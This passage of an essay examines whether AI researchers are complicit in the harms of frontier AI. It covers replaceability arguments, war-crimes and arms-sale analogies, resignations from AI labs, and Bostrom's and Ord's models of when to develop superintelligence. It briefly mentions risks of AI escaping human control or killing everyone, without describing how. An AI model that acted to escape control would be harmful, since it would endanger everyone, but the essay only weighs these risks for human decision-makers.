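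Lepora and Goodin calculate a person's centrality to a wrong from what people could expect beforehand. A second assassin, who will fire only if the first one's gun jams, is therefore complicit even if the first shot kills. But if a substitute were certain to replace a researcher, the researcher's centrality would be zero, and Lepora and Goodin would criticize the researcher much less than Kutz would.

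### Three contributors

The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 1. They assume that a company does something very wrong in building a frontier model (B = 1). The contributors are the company researcher who devised the model's core training method, an engineer there who maintains the software that collects and filters data, and an academic whose openly published paper the company used. The academic appears twice because the date of the paper matters. The last column halves each person's contribution to represent a good chance that someone else would have made it.

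| Contributor | R | C | S | Blame | Blame if replaceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the method | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Data engineer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Academic, paper from 2013 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Academic, paper from 2026 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Being replaceable halves the second academic's blame but lowers the author's by only a fifth and the engineer's by an eighth. The second academic is to blame only for contributing, whereas the two employees are also to blame for sharing the company's aims. The academic of 2013 is not to blame, because hardly anyone then could have known what the paper would lead to.

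These results depend heavily on the plus sign in Reagle's equation. If all the factors were multiplied, halving the contribution would halve everybody's blame. The equation also omits B from its second half, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, which can't be right. It also isn't obvious what the wrongdoers' purpose is, since nobody at an AI company wants a catastrophe. If sharing the purpose means wanting people to be harmed, S is zero for everyone, and the author's blame falls to 0.6, or to 0.3 if the author was replaceable.

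Kutz would judge the same people differently. The author and the data engineer joined the project on purpose, so both are accountable for what the company does. The academic did not join it, so Kutz's complicity principle doesn't apply to them, even if the paper was indispensable. For Gardner, all three contributed, so each has something to justify once we have settled what they knew and intended. Lepora and Goodin would be most lenient with the data engineer, and Kutz with the academic.

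An author who also helped decide to build and release the model may be a co-principal rather than an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book, describes co-principals as people who carry out a wrong together, each of whom is fully responsible for it. This would apply more clearly to a company's leaders than to most of its staff.

### Whether there is a wrong to be complicit in

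All these theories assume that someone is doing wrong. If frontier AI does far more good than harm, and its developers treat people fairly, there is nothing to be complicit in. The contributors would then deserve credit rather than blame, though less credit if they were replaceable.

Critics of the companies more often say that they wrong everyone by exposing them to a danger they never agreed to. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people on the road. If building frontier AI is like that, contributors become complicit as soon as the danger exists, even if no disaster follows. But sober drivers also put others at risk, and we accept this because the risk is small and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. Whether building AI is more like drunk driving or sober driving depends on how large the risk is, who benefits, and whether the people exposed to it have any say.

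Some insiders think the risk from AI is very large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Most people would not accept odds like these from a driver. Even so, an employee who believes these estimates might think their own company makes a disaster less likely, even though it contributes to the danger.

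Replaceability also works differently for risks than for completed harms. If two companies each create an independent 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. The second company can't excuse itself by saying that the first had already created the danger, because its own model almost doubled the risk. It has a better excuse if the first company would otherwise have built a second model just as dangerous.

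### The plea in an international court

On 16 July 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, Dražen Erdemović served in a squad that shot Muslim prisoners at a farm near Pilica. He killed about 70 of them. He told the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) that he had refused at first, and that his comrades had told him to stand with the victims if he felt sorry for them. "If I had refused, I would have been killed together with the victims," he said (Judge Stephen's opinion, ICTY 1997). He pleaded guilty, and in 1996 the judges sentenced him to ten years in prison.

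On 7 October 1997 the appeal judges ruled by three to two that duress, meaning a threat that leaves a person no reasonable choice, was not a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people. ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997), the tribunal's own summary, gives the reasons of two judges in the majority, McDonald and Vohrah. They wanted to deter soldiers from killing the defenceless, and thought that someone trained to fight can be expected to resist threats better than a civilian. They also said that a court can reduce the sentence because of duress, even to nothing.

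Antonio Cassese, the tribunal's president, dissented and set four conditions for duress. The threat must be to life or limb, there must be no other way to escape it, the act must not be out of proportion to the threat, and the accused must not have brought the situation on himself. Killing an innocent person normally fails the third condition, because one life is worth as much as another. But Cassese thought the condition could be met if the victims were going to die whatever the accused did. He cited an Italian court that acquitted Masetti, who had commanded an execution squad in the Second World War. The court found that if Masetti had died for refusing, his death would have been useless, because others would have shot the two prisoners anyway.

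Cassese accepted part of the replaceability argument, but only for someone whose own life was in danger. He reasoned that if the victims were certain to die anyway, the main reason for asking the accused to sacrifice himself was gone, though that certainty alone was no excuse. He added that Erdemović should lose the defence of duress if he had volunteered for a unit that he knew, or should have known, meant to break the laws of war. Erdemović later pleaded guilty to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity, and in 1998 the tribunal reduced his sentence to five years, partly because of the duress.

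Neither side's reasoning does much to excuse an AI researcher. Nobody threatens to shoot people who turn down a job at a frontier company, and nearly everyone who works at one chose to. The comparison is limited, though, because these judges were deciding whether a man was guilty of shooting prisoners, whereas building AI models is legal and its dangers are uncertain.

### Selling arms that others would sell

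The philosopher Victor Tadros imagines a soldier who is about to kill a villager but offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. The traveller has almost nothing at stake, and the villager is no worse off if the traveller accepts, yet Tadros thinks accepting is surely wrong. Christensen uses this case in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* to examine what he calls the inconsequence argument, the replaceability argument as politicians apply it to weapons.

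In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" and said the police could buy the gas from the United States. Christensen notes that the traveller has to kill the villager to get the jellybeans, whereas an arms exporter makes a profit even if nobody ever fires the weapons. In this respect AI researchers are closer to the exporter, since their plans don't depend on anyone coming to harm. Christensen thinks there is still something exploitative about profiting from the fact that a victim's oppressor has other suppliers.

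Christensen also doubts that such arms sales make no difference. Another seller in the market may lower the price, so that a government can afford more weapons. A sale can also harm the victims through what it expresses towards them, and he argues that this harm adds to the damage the weapons do, rather than replacing harm another seller would have done. The seller also needs evidence that someone else would supply the weapons. Christensen imagines an official who approves a sale without checking whether other suppliers exist, and happens to be right that they do. The official still seems to have acted wrongly, because so much was at stake for other people. A researcher who says "someone else would have done it" without checking is in much the same position.

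The Trump administration used the same argument in 2019, after American lawmakers voted to stop sending weapons to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Yousif, in *‘If we don’t sell them arms, someone else will’ is a myth*, writes that governments can change suppliers, but that doing so costs money and creates tactical and strategic problems. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), on its page *They say*, also denies that anyone could easily replace British weapons. CAAT exists to oppose such sales, but its claim is plausible for fighter aircraft, which depend on the manufacturer for parts and training, though much less so for tear gas. Whether the argument's factual premises hold therefore depends on the product, as it does on the researcher.

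### Why Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In his 1985 account, his doubts grew in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany. The physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat explains in *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave.

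Security officers had a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. But he thought these scientists, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most of the others were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

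Rotblat's departure probably didn't delay the bomb noticeably, and because he had to keep quiet, it could hardly persuade anyone else to leave. Gardner's account of justification explains his decision better than its effects do. Rotblat had taken part to prevent something worse, so when that danger disappeared, his justification did too. He never claimed that leaving would stop the project.

After leaving the project, he moved into medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition on atomic energy, and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His departure may have made people more willing to listen to him, though several scientists who stayed until the end also campaigned for arms control. He wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation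 arose.

### Resignations from AI companies

In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced that he had left, and called the race to build artificial general intelligence "a very risky gamble". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counts at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February 2026, for varying reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users. She objected to how OpenAI meant to make money, so her objection would not apply to every company that builds such models.

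Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was closer to a refusal to build the technology at all. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he left the industry altogether. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that he described Anthropic's staff as caught in a race, which they justified by believing no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

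Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He also thought fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped justify pressing on.

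By the earlier estimates, losing one ordinary researcher delays a large company's work by hours. But the post announcing Coxon's resignation had more than 115 million views within days, and Hubinger and another senior Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what he said. Fortune (2026) observes that more senior people had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, but that this time it reached more people. Amodei published his call for a slower pace the same week, but he gave other reasons for it, so the timing is weak evidence that Coxon influenced him. Most people who resign get far less attention, and a researcher deciding whether to leave shouldn't count on getting as much as Coxon did.

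The effect of leaving also depends on the kind of work a person did. Coxon and Sharma both left Anthropic, but Coxon had made its models more capable, while Sharma had made them safer. Sharma's departure may therefore increase the harm if his successor is less able.

### Whether refusal only keeps one's hands clean

People who stay sometimes argue that if the work will go ahead regardless, a resignation helps only the person who resigns. They accuse those who leave of caring more about their own innocence than about the people in danger. Glover had a similar worry about Solzhenitsyn's principle that evil may come into the world, but not through me.

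Gardner thought this objection and Solzhenitsyn's principle both mistakenly treat wrongs as things that happen by themselves and taint whoever is nearby. Wrongs are things people do, and each of us can decide only what we do ourselves. He compared this to keeping a promise. Other people can remind me of my promise, help me keep it, and may care about it as much as I do, but nobody else can keep it for me, and wanting to keep it doesn't make me vain.

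The accusation also loses force as the replaceability argument gets stronger. If a substitute would do exactly the same work, refusing leaves the potential victims no worse off, so the person who refuses isn't putting a clear conscience ahead of their welfare. In Coxon's case, the loss was his own shares. The accusation has real force only when staying would protect someone, and then the researcher isn't fully replaceable. Gardner himself believed that a person may sometimes have to commit one wrong to prevent others from committing many more.

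Refusing can also change what happens if enough people do it. In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued assigned sides on whether it is ethical to work at companies that advance AI capabilities. Lawrence, arguing that it isn't, said that the world would be better if people didn't do things they believed were bad. A company can replace a researcher who refuses partly because others with the same doubts will take the job. If they all followed Lawrence's rule, there would be fewer substitutes, and it would be true less often that someone else would do the work.

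## Whether hastening the inevitable is wrong

Even if refusing to build a technology can't stop it, enough refusals might delay it. A researcher who believes frontier AI is coming regardless still has to ask whether it matters that their work makes it come a little sooner.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, a general form of the belief in inevitability. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even a capability that nobody made a priority would eventually be obtained, because better instruments and wider knowledge would reduce the effort needed to almost nothing. The conjecture could be false, because a physically possible technology might be too hard to develop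 with any amount of effort, or people might keep inventing other things and never develop it.

The conjecture doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive, in what order, or whether anyone will use them. Even Barnett and colleagues accept that people have one real choice about full automation, which is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

### Hastening a death

Every murder victim would have died eventually, so if inevitability excused people who bring an event forward, killing would never be wrong. A killer takes the time the victim had left. A nurse who poisons a terminally ill patient with a week to live takes that week, and courts treat this as homicide.

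On the counterfactual account of harm, poisoning a dying patient is far less harmful than poisoning a healthy one. Many people would still call both acts murder and consider them almost equally bad, since neither victim agreed to die. On either view, the fact that the patient was already dying does not by itself excuse the poisoner.

Hastening an inevitable event can also change who dies. Suppose a dam is certain to burst on Friday, and 100 people a day are moving out of the valley below. Someone who breaks it on Thursday takes a day of life from the people who would have stayed, and kills 100 others who would have escaped. If there is a drought, breaking it early also helps farmers downstream, who get their water a day sooner. Frontier AI resembles the dam if people are using the time before it arrives to make it safer.

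### One day earlier, in numbers

If a powerful AI system arrives a day earlier, its benefits start a day sooner. Any catastrophe it would have caused also comes a day sooner, and people have one day less to reduce the risk of one.

The following example is illustrative, and its figures for AI are assumptions, not forecasts. There are 8.2 billion people, and the system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone when it arrives. If it doesn't, it halves the 170,000 deaths that now occur each day, and each person it saves lives another 20 years. A day of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and each person who escapes a catastrophe as a result has 40 years left. Arriving a day earlier then has these effects:

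- earlier catastrophe: 8.2 billion × 0.1 × 1 day = 2.2 million person-years lost
- earlier benefits: 85,000 × 20 years × 0.9 = 1.5 million person-years gained
- lost preparation: 8.2 billion × 0.0001 × 40 years = 33 million person-years lost

The effect of lost preparation is almost nine times as large as the other two effects combined, because people who would have escaped the catastrophe lose 40 years of life, while an earlier catastrophe shortens the lives of those who would have died in it anyway by only one day.

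It is also the effect we know least about. Governments count people and deaths, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. The assumed reduction of 0.01 percentage points a day can't continue for long, because it would eliminate the whole 10 percent risk in 1,000 days. This table varies that rate and how long people live after AI saves them.

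| What a day of preparation does to the risk | Net effect of arriving a day earlier, if each person AI saves gains 20 years | The same, if each gains 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 0.1 points | −329 million person-years | −327 million |
| Lowers it by 0.01 points | −34 million | −32 million |
| Lowers it by 0.001 points | −4.0 million | −2.5 million |
| Nothing | −0.7 million | +0.8 million |
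| Raises it by 0.001 points | +2.6 million | +4.1 million |

If each person gains 20 years of life, it is better for AI to arrive earlier only if waiting raises the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.0002 percentage points a day. If each person gains 40 years, it is better for AI to arrive earlier unless preparation lowers the risk by at least 0.00025 points a day, or about 0.09 points a year. If the starting risk is below about 7 percent, the earlier benefits outweigh the harm of an earlier catastrophe even with the 20-year figure.

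Published models don't settle which row is right. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models rivals who may agree to pause. The chance of a global catastrophe in this model is 80 percent if they race and 6.7 percent if they all keep to a 24-month pause, an average fall of 0.1 percentage points a day, though some of that may come from ending the race rather than from the extra time. A third year of pausing lowers the chance only to 2.3 percent, or 0.012 points a day. If safety work instead removed a tenth of a 10 percent risk each year, an extra day would lower the risk by about 0.003 points, but this rate, like the others, comes from assumptions.

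Suppose an average researcher brings the system forward by about five hours, as estimated earlier. With the 20-year figure, the second row of the table then implies a loss of about 7 million person-years. The loss is about 150,000 person-years if preparation achieves nothing, and zero if another company would have built the system first. So a researcher can't dismiss a change of five hours as trivial, but can't say with any confidence how much harm it does.

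### The case for speed

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Barnett and colleagues think automating all jobs would lead to cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. They also expect vast material abundance, and think we might eliminate chronic pain, improve our own minds and increase our capacity for joy. If they are right, slowing AI down may mean that some people die before these benefits arrive. A patient who dies a week before a cure gains nothing from its being inevitable. So inevitability excuses neither people who delay a benefit nor people who hasten a disaster.

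Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the fullest recent argument for quickly developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing isn't safe, because the disease will kill the patient.

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once increases average life expectancy when

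(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 percent.

The choice isn't only between launching now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks it, m₀ the death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the death rate afterwards. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

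t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% of what remains | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
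| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays before launch make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate speed. Launching early is better if progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, launching immediately is the best choice, but if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch.

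Bostrom's death rate also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. To get an average of 40 years of remaining life, he assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 percent of the population a year, because most people alive now are decades from death. Using that rate in the formula raises the best wait for a 20 percent risk that shrinks by a tenth each year from eight months to about 11 years. That is too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it shows that the short waits in the table depend heavily on his simplified death rate.

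Bostrom's argument is stronger for the old, the sick and the very poor, who, he points out, have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Anyone who thinks society should give priority to the worst off therefore has another reason to favor speed.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. This plan could justify researchers who bring the capability forward, but only if somebody then pauses. Bostrom notes that any lead the front-runner has is a small number of months, and a company with so short a lead may not feel able to stop.

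### The case for waiting

Bostrom's 2026 calculations count only people already alive. Including future generations changes the answer enormously, as Bostrom showed in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He imagined a civilisation that eventually spread through our local supercluster of galaxies, which has about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay.

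Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed, though this argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future lasts one billion years and each year is about equally valuable, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 1 percent of that time, or 10 million years. Even a reduction of a billionth of a percentage point would justify waiting a day. He added that people who care only about those who are alive now or certain to exist should give speed more weight. His two papers therefore differ mainly in whose lives he counts.

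When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, several readers objected that calculating the life expectancy of people alive today leaves out what those people want to happen after they die, including their children's happiness and humanity's survival. One reader feared a future worse than extinction, in which a few people use AI to dominate everybody else forever. Another asked why Bostrom had given so little attention to extending life through ordinary medical research. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the existing-people view all things considered, and was examining it as one component of a more complex ethics. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

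Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. His objection also applies to hastening. If people need time to understand a risk and decide whether to accept it, hastening it takes away some of that time, even if those people would have accepted the risk.

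### Bringing the end forward too

Many people assume that faster progress is good because life tends to get better. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord tests this by representing the value of human life in each year as a curve, v(t), that continues until humanity ends. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. Ord asks what happens if all progress comes earlier by a short time, δ.

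The answer depends on what ends humanity. If the end has a fixed date, for instance because an asteroid is on its way, people skip a period at today's level and gain one at the final level:

change in value ≈ (v_end − v_now) × δ.

If progress itself brings about the end, for instance through a dangerous invention, the end moves forward as well. People still skip a period at today's level, but nothing replaces it:

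change in value ≈ −v_now × δ.

Suppose a year is worth 1 unit now and will be worth 5 at the end. Moving all progress forward by a year gains 4 units if the end date stays fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. In a shorter essay for the research group Forethought, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this loss to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

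Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely. He also notes, as an exception, that moving forward sooner may let humanity skip some of the risk from other dangers it faces while it waits. Binder (2021) builds on this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them but carries a 10 percent risk of its own. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.18 percentage points (0.2 percent of the 90 percent chance of success).

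Ord's framework also shows how replaceability limits a contributor's effect. If somebody else was bound to make the same invention, even the inventor of a tool that makes all later research 1 percent faster has only brought forward the start of that faster research. Ord thinks this was probably true of farming, which people developed independently in at least five parts of the world.

### The order of arrival

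Even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, the order in which they arrive matters. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but can affect how fast different technologies develop. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers, a policy he called differential technological development. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. If a vaccine arrives two years after the weapon, it can't help the people killed in those two years, even if it was just as inevitable.

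Bostrom also used this argument for developing superintelligence early. He thought superintelligence could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology, but developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The argument can therefore support faster AI development if another danger is coming and AI would help people deal with it.

Ord argues that if advancing everything at once would be bad but advancing some things would be good, then advancing the rest is probably even worse than advancing everything. Someone who makes AI more capable can't claim that their work brings the average benefits of progress, because those benefits may come mostly from other kinds of work.

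Many researchers advance capability and safety together. In the illustrative example, a day's preparation is worth 33 million person-years and arriving a day early loses 34 million. A safety researcher's methods might also make models more useful and so bring the system forward by a day. They would still do more good than harm if they achieved as much as three ordinary days of preparation, but more harm than good if they achieved only half a day's worth. Contributors would therefore do better to ask how much protection their work provides for each day it brings the danger forward than whether the technology is coming anyway.

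### When delay makes things worse

Waiting helps only if people use the time well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Work may move to less cooperative countries, or into military programmes if governments exempt them. A temporary pause may become permanent, or leave a stock of unused chips that makes the eventual jump in AI capabilities more sudden. He presents these as possibilities, and adds that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety.

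Delay also prolongs the danger from models that already exist. Gan separates state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model of a given ability exists, from step hazard, which comes from advancing to a more capable one. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more time, so it adds state hazard, and it reduces step hazard only if people learn something in the meantime. A pause is therefore more attractive when most of the danger comes from models nobody has built yet.

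A rival can use the time too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a pause. Once both sides have kept to the pause for 24 months, the follower would need less than six. The longer the pause, the more one side could gain by breaking it.

Gan's model combines these pressures with the uncertain value of preparation. A regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the delay the company has 30 months. Safety research must cut the danger of the most capable model by a factor of 57 to keep it under the ceiling, which means halving the danger almost six times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the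 research alone takes about 17 months. If the research is only half as productive, it takes 34 months, more than the company has, and the regulator must accept either more danger or a longer delay that could let the rival overtake.

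## Taking part to keep out someone worse

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and wants to refuse. The colleague replies that refusing won't close the laboratory and the job will go to another chemist, who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

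The substitute for Glover's weapons scientist would have done the same work equally well. But George's substitute would do more of the work than George would, so the weapons develop more slowly if George takes the job. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's welfare, therefore has to tell him to accept.

Williams objected that utilitarianism makes this answer obvious. It holds George as responsible for what the keener chemist does if George refuses as for what George does himself, which Williams called negative responsibility. But George has built his life partly around opposing these weapons. If he must set that commitment aside whenever another person's plans make that useful, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, but he didn't think integrity should always come first. In a companion case, a traveller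 called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

Consequentialists usually reply that the people the weapons would kill matter more than whether George's job suits his convictions. Peter Railton's *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) offers a subtler reply, that people with deep commitments may do more good over a lifetime than people who calculate the consequences of every choice. A consequentialist can therefore want chemists to loathe weapons work, even if that occasionally leads one to refuse a job he should have taken.

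The consequentialist reply is strong if George knows that the other chemist would be worse, as he does in Williams's story. In real life, he would have only the word of a colleague who was trying to fill the post.

### The argument at Anthropic

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to a whole company. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, calls developing a technology the company considers dangerous "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic thinks it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

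Whether AI is coming regardless is disputed. Amodei writes in his second essay on pacing that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. On this view, nobody can yet say that AI is coming regardless, because nobody has seriously tried to pause and negotiate.

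The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he wrote about how AI might escape human control. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do certain good things, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models and setting standards for the industry. He thinks the value of Anthropic doing them probably outweighs its part in speeding up the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

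Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and says that Anthropic could play an important role in that. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He doesn't think its medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. The only viable justification he sees is "the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". He adds that people can misuse this reasoning, for instance if they mainly want to be part of the action.

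Carlsmith doesn't think his own choice depends on Anthropic doing more good than harm. He thinks someone who joins a harmful organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing, but that person's own work may do enough good to outweigh this. Even then, he treats whether taking part is morally permissible as a separate question, close to the one Williams raised about George.

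### Replaceable at one task and not at another

People who use this argument claim to be easy to replace at developing AI but hard to replace at making it safer. They say their company's AI would arrive at about the same time without them, so they do little harm by speeding it up. They also say it would be more dangerous without them, so they do a lot of good by working on its safety.

Both claims can be true. Suppose a researcher's work brings a dangerous system forward by c hours and adds safety research worth s hours of preparation. In the earlier illustrative example, a day of preparation was worth about as much as a day of delay, so the two can be compared directly. Let r_c be the share of the first effect that would have happened without the researcher, and r_s the share of the second. Joining does more good than harm if

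s(1 − r_s) > c(1 − r_c).

With invented figures of c = 5 and s = 1, the results are:

| Speeding-up that would have happened anyway | Safety work that would have happened anyway | Hours brought forward | Hours of preparation added | Net hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

If the two shares are equal, they cancel out, and a harmful job stays harmful. The argument works only if one skill is scarcer than the other, and in this example it has to be much scarcer. The earlier labour-market calculations suggested that others would make up for between a third and four fifths of a lost researcher's work. If they made up for four fifths, this researcher would do more harm than good.

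Safety skills are plausibly scarcer. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, while Ben, in his debate with Lawrence, guessed that AI companies employ about 100 safety researchers. But even a small profession can have ten good applicants for every post. Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety community's talent. If the complaint is right, the next safety researcher to join Anthropic is easier to replace there, and might have been harder to replace at a nonprofit or a government agency.

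George does good by being worse at the job than his rival, which most applicants can't do. A frontier company tries to hire whoever will advance its models most, so the person who gets a capabilities job probably speeds up AI at least as much as the runner-up would have. Someone who joins has to do good some other way, such as by doing different work or influencing decisions.

The same test is harder for a company to pass. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' behaviour but also speeds up the field. So Anthropic is least able to say that somebody else would have made the same advances when it is in the lead, which is also when it has the most influence over safety.

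### The rival and the race

Anyone who takes part to keep out someone worse has to know who that is. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. The risk of extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds it, 60 percent if the second does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. By rushing and winning, the first country lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if its rival was also rushing, but raises it by 40 points if the rival would have held back.

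Let p be the chance that the rival would hold back if the first country did. Suppose that the first country always wins if it rushes. Rushing then lowers the risk of extinction only if

50 < 10p + 60(1 − p), or p < 0.2.

So the country has to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will rush. If it would win only half the time against a rushing rival, it has to be about 89 percent sure. Someone who also cares a lot about which country ends up in charge would not need to be as sure.

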